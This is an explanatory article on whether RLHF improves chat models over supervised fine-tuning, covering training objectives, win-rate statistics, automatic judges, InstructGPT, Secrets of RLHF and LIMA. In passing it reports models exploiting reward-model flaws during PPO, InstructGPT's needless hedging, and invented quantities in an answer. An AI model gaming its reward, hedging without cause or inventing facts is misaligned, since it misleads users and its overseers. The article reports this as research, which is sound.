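# Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF: why comparisons of chat models stay inconclusive

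## How chat models are trained and how they are compared

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns only to predict text. They then train it to behave like an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns from people's judgements of which answer is better. Researchers have compared the results since 2022, and they disagree about how much RLHF adds to SFT, or whether it adds much beyond a more pleasing manner. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who or what judged the answers and which test was used.

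### From base model to assistant

Given a stretch of text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It is not trained to treat a question as something to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might simply continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. The book also shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed a sentence about the US president in 2006. The text correctly begins with George W. Bush, but continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. The model can supply the fact but has not learned to stop after giving it.

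SFT supplies that habit. The training data are pairs of a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the whole answer. That probability is a product over tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token of the example answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training nudges the parameters until the example answers become likely. This is the same loss as in base training, except that developers usually leave the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

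The example answers can come from people or from a stronger model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 SFT prompts with answers written by hired labellers. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million examples, most of them machine-written.

SFT raises the probability of one given answer but provides no information about which other answers would be better or worse.

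### Training on preferences

Preference training uses comparisons between answers, which people often find easier to provide than good answers of their own. In classic RLHF, labellers first rank several answers to the same prompt (four to nine for InstructGPT). Developers then train a reward model on the rankings. This is a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single score *r* for a prompt and an answer.

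To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to choose either. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training sets the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

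The assumption is a strong one. It implies that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that real people's preferences need not follow this pattern. Disagreement between people also limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%.

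The last step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the parameters towards answers with high scores. The target is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the SFT model it started as. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly even though it is unlike its training data.

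Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with a simpler method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the problem above, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward expresses it through the model's own probabilities, so no separate reward model is needed. DPO trains on a stored set of answer pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the reference point. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

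In AI feedback (often called RLAIF), a language model instead of a person picks the better answer, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Even training called RLHF can be done without new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), the report on an open training recipe, uses the term for reinforcement learning against any learned reward model. The recipe uses an existing open reward model, and its developers collected no new human labels.

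### What "SFT against RLHF" usually means

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and its objective includes that SFT model, so nearly every comparison of the two methods involves an RLHF model that also depends on SFT. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, would ideally have trained one copy of a base model by SFT alone and another by preferences alone. Earlier work had found that some SFT was a necessary first step, so they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90% for AI feedback.

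Most studies therefore compare SFT with SFT plus preference training. The second model gets another round of training and usually another source of information, so unless the study matched the data, a better result may not be due to the method. The SFT baseline may also reflect preference data. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data and picked the final version by its reward-model score, so the labellers' preferences influenced the choice of the "SFT only" model too.

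SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in where the training text comes from. In SFT the model learns from answers somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it updates on answers it generated itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this standard distinction in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. DPO in its common form falls between the two, since it learns from preferences but over a fixed collection of answers.

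Many current pipelines also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which complicates the comparison further. Unlike RLHF, RLVR does not use human preferences. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this signal is sparse, because the model gets one number for a whole answer and no indication of which tokens contributed to the result.

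Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They released the model after each stage, which makes it unusually good material for comparisons, but the effects of the stages are still hard to separate. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version, SFT used about 2.2 million examples and DPO about 260,000 pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), and the SFT began from a model that had already had SFT on long reasoning traces. The reinforcement learning stage also included some general chat, where no exact check exists. Some recipes have more stages. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then the training of twelve specialist models, and finally a stage that combines them into one.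 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that progress now depends more on how such stages fit together than on any one objective. If that is right, a comparison between two finished commercial models can tell us very little about SFT and RLHF as methods. Comparing the methods requires checkpoints from a single pipeline or models trained for the purpose.

### Three yardsticks

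The oldest way to compare chat models is to show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer is preferred. The judges may be paid labellers with written instructions, as for InstructGPT, or members of the public, as on the website Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models.

Votes are slow to collect, so researchers often use a language model as an automatic judge to read both answers and pick the better one. AlpacaEval, the test Sharma and colleagues used, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and reports the model's win rate.

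A ground-truth benchmark consists of tasks with known answers, such as competition maths, multiple-choice science questions or code that must pass tests. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right, so it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

The two kinds of score can rank the same models quite differently. Ettinger and colleagues report both for a range of models, four of which show this difference. MATH and AIME 2024 are maths tests with known answers. AlpacaEval 2 is a version of AlpacaEval, and its scores here are adjusted for answer length.

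| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 96.2% | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B version | 92.6% | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.4% | 28.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.2% | 15.7% | 81.9% |

Qwen 2.5 ranks last of the four models at maths but first on AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge. The R1 model solves more than four times as many AIME problems as Qwen but does worst by far on AlpacaEval. The rankings differ because solving hard maths problems and writing answers that a judge likes are different abilities. If a study measures only one of them, its ranking depends on which one it chose.

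In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well automatic judges stand in for people by having five judge models judge again 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes between nine systems. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and between about a tenth and a fifth of the verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Agreement with the human votes was low, with the median judge reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

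Over thousands of votes, such errors sometimes averaged out and left the ranking of systems intact. Of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human favourite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that favourite in 22. GPT-6 Luna clearly favoured one system in only 14 pairs and was right in about seven, no better than chance. A stronger judge was not always more reliable, since the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the voters less than Haiku did.

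Voters surely account for some of the low agreement. Each vote came from one person on one occasion, and if that person chose the worse answer, every competent judge will disagree with the vote. Han and Kim also stress that agreeing with Arena voters is different from being correct. But anyone who uses an automatic judge in place of human votes needs to check it against some human votes first. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this by comparing the judge with people on a small sample, estimating the judge's errors, and using the estimate to correct the win rate. On Chatbot Arena data, uncorrected win rates from GPT-4.1-mini could distort the human ranking, and corrected win rates recovered it better.

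### How much a win rate can tell

Suppose that a model trained with RLHF beats its SFT version on 54% of 300 prompts, with no ties. The prompts are a sample from all the prompts one might have used, and another 300 would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* independent questions is

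$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 48% to 60%. That range includes 50%, so the result does not rule out a tie. The same 54% over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would give roughly 51% to 57%, which just about does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%, a study needs about 1,200 prompts.

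The formula assumes that questions are independent. When several questions are about the same passage, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and Miller found a threefold difference on one reading test. Benchmarks with known answers have the same problem. But when two models take the same test, subtracting their scores question by question usually gives a narrower interval, because both tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

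All of this concerns random variation in the choice of prompts. Using more prompts does not correct for a biased judge.

Suppose a judge scores each answer by its quality, plus 0.5 if it has some stylistic feature, such as bullet points or greater length. If two models give answers of equal quality but only one adds the feature, that model wins σ(0.5), or about 62%, of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. On 300 prompts, the confidence interval would run from about 57% to 68%, which excludes a tie, and a larger test would only estimate the 62% more precisely. A model that improved its quality by 0.5 without changing its style would also win 62% of the time, so the win rate cannot show whether a model's lead comes from quality or style.

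If labellers have such a taste, a good reward model will learn it, because it is trained to predict their choices. The RLHF step then makes the chat model use the feature much more often, even if the taste is mild. Suppose the SFT model uses the feature in 20% of its answers, the feature adds 0.5 to the reward, all answers are otherwise equally good, and β is 0.1. Under the exact solution behind DPO, the probability of each answer with the feature is multiplied by exp(0.5/0.1), about 148, before rescaling. The trained model will use the feature in about 97% of its answers.

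The two methods are hard to compare mainly because RLHF maximises predicted preference, and a preference test then scores the model on roughly what it was trained to do, whereas the SFT model only imitated examples. For InstructGPT, the reward model learned to predict labellers' choices, and the main measure of success was also labellers' choices, though on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. With AI feedback, the overlap can be complete. Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same instructions, to label the training pairs and to compute the final win rates. They did this deliberately to avoid a mismatch between the two sets of preferences, and it shows clearly whether training achieved its aim. However, it cannot reveal a quirk in the judge's preferences, because the same quirk is present in the training labels and the test.

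Zhang and Ranganath defend the win rate. They argue that an evaluation that respects preference data must rise with the probability of being preferred and weight each prompt and answer by how often it occurs. They prove that only the win rate, or a version of it that transforms the preference probabilities without changing their order, meets both conditions. RLHF optimises a measure of this kind if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. SFT does not, even when trained only on preferred answers, and in general it cannot reach the highest possible win rate. This supports RLHF when the goal is to produce preferred answers, but it is an equally good reason to expect SFT to lose on a preference test whatever else it does well. The proof covers only what can be learned from preferences alone, so it does not rule out scoring models against correct answers where these are available.

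Comparing models by human preference favours RLHF but doesn't guarantee that it wins, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people and optimisation can fail. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods which target the win rate directly did worse in practice than they should in theory, because they are hard to optimise. When new human judges prefer the RLHF model, its training has at least succeeded in producing answers that people prefer.

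Preference may be exactly what the developer wants. Labellers classed about 57% of the InstructGPT prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. A request for a bedtime story has no single correct answer, so for most purposes the story users prefer is the better one, even if they prefer it for its style. But the same win rate doesn't establish that the model knows more or makes fewer mistakes, so Ouyang and colleagues also needed tests on public benchmarks.

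## InstructGPT: preferred by raters, weaker on some public benchmarks

The case for RLHF over SFT alone comes largely from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study. Hired raters clearly preferred the RLHF models, but those models did worse on several tests with known answers. All the models in the study are long obsolete, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, still uses the same order of training, with SFT before preference training.

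### The data and the models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers, choosing people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings mostly matched the researchers' own. They wrote the example answers, ranked model outputs for the reward model, and later judged the finished models. They made up some of the prompts themselves. Others came from customers who had tried earlier, SFT-only versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues give these sizes for the training sets:

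| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | one written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | none |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how much a single update can change the model, because large changes tend to ruin it.

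The SFT examples were short, with a median answer of 18 tokens on prompts written by labellers and 39 on customers' prompts. The researchers often built several examples from one labeller's instruction by attaching different sets of solved cases to it, so the examples were less varied than the same number of separate instructions would have been. The rankings gave more data per prompt. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from earlier RLHF models.

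OpenAI applied these methods to its base model GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. All three used the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI trained two kinds of RLHF model, one with PPO alone and one that combined PPO with continued training on pretraining text. The name InstructGPT refers to the second kind.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions attached. They used about a million examples from each collection and kept the version of each model that their own reward model scored highest. Both are also SFT models, trained on about 70 times as many different examples as the SFT model that learned from labellers' answers.

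### What the labellers preferred

Labellers compared each model's answers to the test prompts with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and preferred InstructGPT of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points). They preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples in it. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

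A win rate of 73% is also closer to the maximum than it seems, because labellers often disagree. If every labeller has the same chance *p* of picking the better answer, two of them will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The 72.6% agreement among the training labellers then puts *p* at about 84%. By this rough estimate, a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 84% of the votes.

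Labellers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time. Much of that gap existed before any RLHF. Against the SFT model trained on labellers' answers, FLAN won 29.8% of comparisons and T0 won 26.8%. InstructGPT beat the same SFT model about 73% of the time, so changing the SFT examples mattered roughly as much as adding RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weakness of FLAN and T0 to their training tasks, which are not very diverse and are mostly of kinds that are easy to score automatically, while customers mainly wanted open-ended writing.

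Applied to the 73% and 70% win rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that InstructGPT should beat FLAN about 87% of the time, well above the observed 78%. The model could still hold for individual prompts, since win rates averaged over prompts may not follow its formula, but the gap is a reason not to combine win rates from different comparisons to predict another.

To test whether RLHF had only fitted the model to the preferences of its 40 original labellers, OpenAI hired others who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. They came from the same two agencies, Upwork and Scale AI. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%). The preference was therefore not limited to the first group, though it could still be limited to similar contractors working under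 OpenAI's instructions. It also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although InstructGPT did slightly worse on these at the larger sizes.

### Losses on tests with known answers

The researchers also ran every model on public benchmarks. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The reading tests use F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Translation uses BLEU, a similar measure against a reference translation. The last two rows show the percentage of correct choices.

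| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

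PPO alone scored 14 points lower than SFT on SQuAD, and at least 8 points lower on DROP, QuAC and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". The largest drops were on tests where the model writes its own answer and extra words lower the score, so some of the loss may come from the form of the answers rather than their content. On HellaSwag and RTE, where the model only chooses between options, PPO did slightly better than SFT.

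SFT also lowered GPT-3's scores on translation and HellaSwag by about 5 points. With no solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after SFT, and PPO lowered it only slightly more, to 13.1.

The remedy was to add a third term to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$$

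Here *z* is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ (27.8 in the final models) sets how much weight that text gets. The model keeps learning to predict ordinary text while it learns to score higher on the reward model. Training used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. Adding this text recovered most of the lost benchmark performance and hardly affected labellers' preferences, but some losses remained, especially in translation and on DROP.

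The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near where it started and would have been a simpler fix. On the smallest model, even a hundredfold increase in β did not restore the reading scores, and the reward dropped sharply. This may be because the penalty applies only to answers to the customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely involve.

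The model in the last column compares well with SFT, but its training included pretraining text, while the SFT model trained only on labellers' answers. Adding pretraining text might have raised the SFT model's scores too. The fairest test of how RLHF affected these abilities is therefore to compare PPO alone with SFT, and PPO scored lower on four of the six benchmarks.

### What the study did not match

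The models behind the 73% win rate differed in the amount of human work used to train them as well as in method. The RLHF model was trained on the labellers' example answers plus tens of thousands of rankings. The study didn't include an SFT model trained on the extra example answers labellers could have written in the time they spent ranking, so it doesn't show how well such a model would have done.

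The prompts also differed, which may matter more. Labellers supplied nearly 90% of the SFT prompts, whereas customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the prompts for PPO and the test. The SFT model was therefore trained on 1,430 customer prompts, while RLHF used more than 26,000 with ranked responses.

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the large SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training InstructGPT took 60. Both figures are small beside the 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, but InstructGPT's is about twelve times the SFT model's. RLHF also started from a different SFT model than the one InstructGPT was compared with. The starting model had gone through the example answers twice instead of 16 times, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This difference is probably minor, since the researchers tried several starting models and found that the choice made little difference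 to the result.

The raters' instructions also overlapped with those behind the training data. The same research team told labellers how to write answers, how to rank them and how to judge the final models, each time asking for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. But labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This difference makes the evaluation a little more independent of the training, though the difference applied to the SFT model's training data as much as to the rankings.

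Such instructions may have contributed to one of InstructGPT's faults, needless hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and what the pumpkin was made of. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model would then have given hedged answers higher scores, and PPO would have trained InstructGPT to hedge even where it made no sense.

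### A second human evaluation, and GPT-4's exams

A year later a group from Fudan University and ByteDance made a similar comparison with openly available models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, worked mainly with versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Their English reward model learned from 160,000 public comparisons, and their Chinese one from about 30,000 that they had paid annotators to make. Annotators then compared the RLHF and SFT models on prompts that neither had trained on. For English the results were:

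| Prompts testing | RLHF better | SFT better | Tie (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

Leaving out ties, RLHF won about 93% of the harmlessness comparisons but only 59% of those on helpfulness. A single figure for "RLHF against SFT" would therefore have depended on how many prompts of each kind the researchers included. The helpfulness result is also less certain, because with these shares a test needs about 140 prompts before a 95% interval excludes an even split.

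A difference in training data can explain the large gap on harmlessness. In the Chinese runs that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the SFT data were a million general instructions, and the PPO stage added 8,000 prompts chosen to test harmlessness. The SFT model may hardly have seen that kind of prompt, and training it on a set of well-written refusals might have closed much of the gap. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a second judge. Its ratings broadly matched the annotators', but they included more ties on harmlessness and showed a bigger improvement in helpfulness.

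Their experiments also suggest why studies of RLHF can disagree even when the data are similar. With a standard version of PPO, the reward kept rising without a matching improvement in human or GPT-4 evaluations, because the model had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Training became reliable only after a set of changes, most importantly a strong KL penalty. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied PPO directly, the model's command of language deteriorated badly. A study may therefore find no benefit from RLHF simply because the training was done badly. As with InstructGPT, successful RLHF lowered scores on a test with known answers, in this case the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, and mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop.

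At a much larger scale, RLHF seems to have barely changed exam knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports average scores of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, with gains on some exams and losses on others. The common interpretation that RLHF adds no knowledge is probably right, but OpenAI tested no model with SFT alone, so the scores can't show which method is better. Multiple-choice questions also don't test most of what either method is supposed to change, because the model only has to pick a letter.

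In the same report, labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, close to InstructGPT's win rate over SFT. GPT-4 also passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top tenth, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. So a win rate of around 70% accompanied a large gain in exam performance for GPT-4 but lower reading scores for InstructGPT.

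### Why RLHF might do better than SFT

These results do not explain why learning from preferences would help when good example answers are available. Goldberg (2023), a specialist in language processing, set out several possible reasons in an essay. One is that SFT penalises a model for departing from the given wording, even when its own wording is just as good. Goldberg found this unconvincing because SFT works well in practice.

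He gave more weight to negative feedback. SFT shows a model only good answers. In learning theory, a teacher who gives only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones, but it is much harder to mislead a learner who can test its own guesses and be told when they are wrong. InstructGPT's training fits the second case, because labellers mostly ranked the SFT models' own outputs, showing which were worse.

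A related argument comes from research on imitation learning. During SFT the model always continues text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, and an early slip may put it in a situation that never occurred in training. Suppose the chance of a slip is 0.1% per token, an answer is 200 tokens long, and one slip spoils everything after it. An answer would then contain about 19 bad tokens on average, compared with 0.2 if the model had learned to recover at once. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text, including its slips, so the model could in principle learn to recover.

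Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this carries over easily to language models, which ordinarily cannot go back and delete a token. (The objection has less force for models that reason at length before answering, since they can correct themselves as they write.) They also prove that a model's own answers are not enough by themselves. They consider a method that treats the demonstrator's answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one, with no one judging either. In its simplest form, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT, because the contribution of the model's own answers cancels out:

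$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

Lowering the probability of every answer the model gives, good or bad, has no net effect, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Negative feedback helps only if someone or something can tell the bad answers from the good. For InstructGPT, labellers did this by ranking answers. Their rankings were also extra data, so the study cannot separate the benefit of negative feedback from the benefit of more data.

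Goldberg's main argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, is that SFT can teach a model to make up facts. If the model has already learned the answer to a training question, SFT trains it to retrieve that answer. But SFT also trains it to give answers it hasn't learned, and from these it may learn to state something plausible whenever asked. The people writing the examples can't easily tell which facts the model has learned. With reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and invented ones should score badly in the long run. Goldberg concluded that SFT alone could not be enough for questions of fact.

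The first half of this has held up well in a direct test. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes experiments on factual questions that varied the share of training examples containing facts new to the model. It reports that models learned these examples more slowly than the others, and that their tendency to make things up rose in proportion as they learned them. This might have hurt InstructGPT's SFT baseline in particular, since 16 passes over the data gave it plenty of time to learn even the slow examples.

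The conclusion that only RL can solve the problem seems too strong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists several studies that instead restricted SFT to facts the model already had. RLHF can also make the problem worse if the reward is wrong. Zheng and colleagues examined the cases where their reward model disagreed most with people and found that it penalized honest admissions of ignorance. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi biscuit, the reward model scored an answer that confidently called it a porridge above one that asked for more information. Human raters also make this kind of mistake.

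InstructGPT's own results on truthfulness are mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 27% of the SFT model's answers as both true and informative, against 75% for PPO alone. The paper's acknowledgements thank two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains from PPO, so this gap supports Goldberg less strongly than it appears to. Human ratings showed only a small improvement over GPT-3. The SFT model could also decline to answer. With an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 85% of its answers were true, though only 21% were both true and informative. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The SFT model did so less often than either, perhaps because its short answers left it less room to invent.

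The best-supported argument is that judging an answer is easier than writing one, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. Training a reward model on comparisons and then optimising against it usually works better in practice than training the chat model on the comparisons directly, as DPO does, even though the reward model cannot contain more information than the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions. In experiments on summarising posts, with the data, starting model and optimisation method held constant, they found evidence against several other explanations for the difference. The remaining explanation is that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, and so easier to learn from limited data. The reward model then narrows the search to answers that a simple judge would favour. They claim only that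 they found the least evidence against this explanation.

InstructGPT fits the idea that judging text is easier than writing it, since a reward model with 6 billion parameters improved a chat model 29 times its size. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which uses pairwise comparisons as the reward for open-ended writing, also fits. Its trained models beat their untrained versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, as one would expect if judging improves more with model size than writing does. Neither result includes a comparison with SFT on an equal amount of data.

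If judging really is easier than writing, RLHF could also produce a model that writes better than the people who taught it. SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples, while RLHF can push it towards answers that labellers would rank above anything they wrote themselves. This depends on the reward model staying accurate for such answers, and on the examples leaving room for improvement, as InstructGPT's did. Asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, one labeller wrote a single line of nine ingredients and misspelt the first. InstructGPT gave a neat list with quantities, which many people would prefer at a glance. But the only quantity in the recipe was half a cup of cheese, so the model had invented most of the amounts, including a pound of beef. The win rates only compare models with each other, so they do not show whether labellers would have chosen InstructGPT's answers over their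 own. Better examples would also raise the standard of the answers SFT teaches, and the 2023 LIMA study tried this with only a thousand examples.

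## LIMA: a thousand demonstrations against an RLHF model

LIMA is a 2023 chat model fine-tuned on just 1,000 example answers, with no preference training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *LIMA* that raters found the model's answers as good as or better than those of an RLHF model from OpenAI in 65% of comparisons. About a third of those were ties, and the two models came from different developers who had started from different base models, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict InstructGPT's.

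### The examples and the test

The researchers, from Meta and three universities, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They took 400 of their examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a public collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were too short, used the first person or referred to other answers. The remaining Stack Exchange answers averaged more than 500 tokens, far longer than InstructGPT's SFT examples.

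LIMA's training went over the examples up to 15 times. Developers usually decide when to stop by checking how well the model predicts unseen text, but LIMA got worse at this while its answers got better. The researchers therefore picked the final version by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, so a little human judgement of outputs went into this SFT model, as it had into InstructGPT's baseline.

The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of authors and 70 taken from Reddit. They admit that the two groups had been in contact, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than a stranger's would. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and judged whether the first was significantly better, the second was, or neither was.

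| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

LIMA was "equal or preferred" to DaVinci003, the RLHF model, in 65% of cases, and DaVinci003 was equal or preferred to LIMA in 56%, because both figures include ties. Two equally good models with 21% ties would each score 60.5%, so LIMA's 65% is only a few points above an even result. Ties inflate LIMA's score more in the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 was equal or preferred in 82% of cases and LIMA in 43%, so LIMA's score being close to half does not mean the two models were nearly even.

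Excluding ties, LIMA won about 56% of roughly 237 comparisons with DaVinci003. The 95% interval is about 49% to 62%, so the human ratings do not quite rule out an even split.

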